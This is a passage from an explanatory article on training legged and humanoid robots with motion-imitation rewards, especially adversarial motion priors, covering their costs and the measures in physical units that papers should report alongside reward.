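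An adversarial motion prior uses a discriminator to give the policy a style reward for motion that resembles the recordings. The policy doesn't have to follow any particular clip, so it can also obey a speed command. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) brought the method from computer graphics to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, using 4.5 seconds of data from a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning.

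Their discriminator outputs a score D, which training pushes towards 1 for the dog's motion and −1 for the robot's. The style reward is

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

The style reward is 1 for motion the discriminator classifies as the dog's, 0.75 for an undecided score of 0, and 0 for motion it clearly classifies as the robot's. The total reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times the task reward, which has only two terms, one for linear speed and one for turning speed. The style reward is never negative, so it also works as an alive bonus.

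Escontrela and colleagues compared this motion-prior reward in simulation with the task reward alone and with a version of Rudin and colleagues' reward that has 13 hand-written style terms. The robot trained on the task reward alone moved by vibrating its legs at high speed with large torques, which the team considered too violent to try on hardware. The robot trained with the motion prior tracked the commanded speed well and had the lowest cost of transport of the three. On the real A1, it switched from pacing to cantering as the commanded speed rose.

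This is good evidence that a few seconds of data can replace a long list of style terms. The energy result is less certain, because the reported cost of transport counts only positive mechanical power and leaves out the heat motors produce while holding torque.

Imitation rewards have since become a common way to train whole-body humanoid controllers. Seo and colleagues combined tracking terms with only light regularisation in theirs, and pushed the simulated robots during training to make the policies more robust. On the real G1, the resulting policies lifted a box and completed a dance of more than two minutes.

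### What motion data costs

The recorded motions have to suit the robot. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (Heyrman, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained two humanoids and the four-legged ANYmal D to copy people and a dog. The team filtered out human motions that the robots could not perform, and their retargeting method discarded dog motions, such as strong bending of the spine, that needed joints ANYmal doesn't have. The trained policies take the raw recording as input, so they need no retargeting once deployed, but training still does because the reward compares the robot with retargeted poses.

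Heyrman and colleagues note that imitation by direct tracking reproduces a motion precisely but typically fails on motions outside the training set, while adversarial methods adapt better but copy less exactly.

A prior can also make a robot perform worse. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one controller to walk, goose-step, climb stairs, run and jump. It found priors most useful for steady, rhythmic gaits. It argues that for running, a prior would tend to produce something closer to a smooth fast walk, without a clear flight phase or a strong push forward. That motion might well look natural but fail the task, the reverse of the HumanoidBench problem.

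Training also takes more computing. Escontrela and colleagues simulated 4 billion steps over 16 hours on one graphics card, about 27 times as many steps as Rudin and colleagues needed to teach ANYmal to climb stairs with a hand-written reward. Seo and colleagues used one card for walking and four for whole-body tracking. Zeng and colleagues collected more than 102 million frames of motion, about 570 hours.

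Motion recordings contain no motor torques, so they can replace style terms more easily than regularisation terms. The humanoid in *Athena-WBC* copied recorded motion but still needed smoothing.

### What to report besides reward

Unlike total reward, measures in physical units can be compared between papers that use different rewards.

| Measure | What to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
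| Task error | speed error in m/s, or success rate with the number of attempts | a high reward earned from other terms |
| Falls | falls per hour or per kilometre, and the terrain | a gait that works only briefly |
| Force | the peak as well as the average, on the feet, joints and any person | spikes that an average hides |
| Energy | joules per metre from the battery | holding torque and wasteful motion |
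| Smoothness | change in action per second and joint acceleration | shaking too small or fast to see |
| Motor temperature | the hottest motor at the end of a long run | one overloaded joint |

The usual measure of imitation is the average distance between points on the robot's body and the same points in the recording. Papers should report this error both relative to the body and in world coordinates, because a robot that marches in place instead of walking forward can have a low body-relative error and a high world error. Zeng and colleagues reduced the body-relative error by more than 10% and the world error by 82% compared with existing humanoid controllers.

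Video shows problems that nobody thought to measure, as it did with the swimmer, but a single chosen clip may show the best of many runs. A fairer selection would include clips from the best, median and worst random seeds, preferably with the contact force plotted alongside. Replacing human viewers with a vision-language model (an AI model that judges images) saves time but adds errors. In the BIRD study, the model's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of about 0.42 on high-scoring policies, almost twice the human raters' error.

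Hardware trials need a count of attempts, successes and human interventions, and a disturbance that others can repeat, such as the weight on a rope used by van Marum and colleagues. Five successes out of five are not conclusive, because a robot that succeeds only 55% of the time will pass all five trials in about one of every 20 such sets. To pass 20 out of 20 equally often, a robot would need a true success rate of about 86%.
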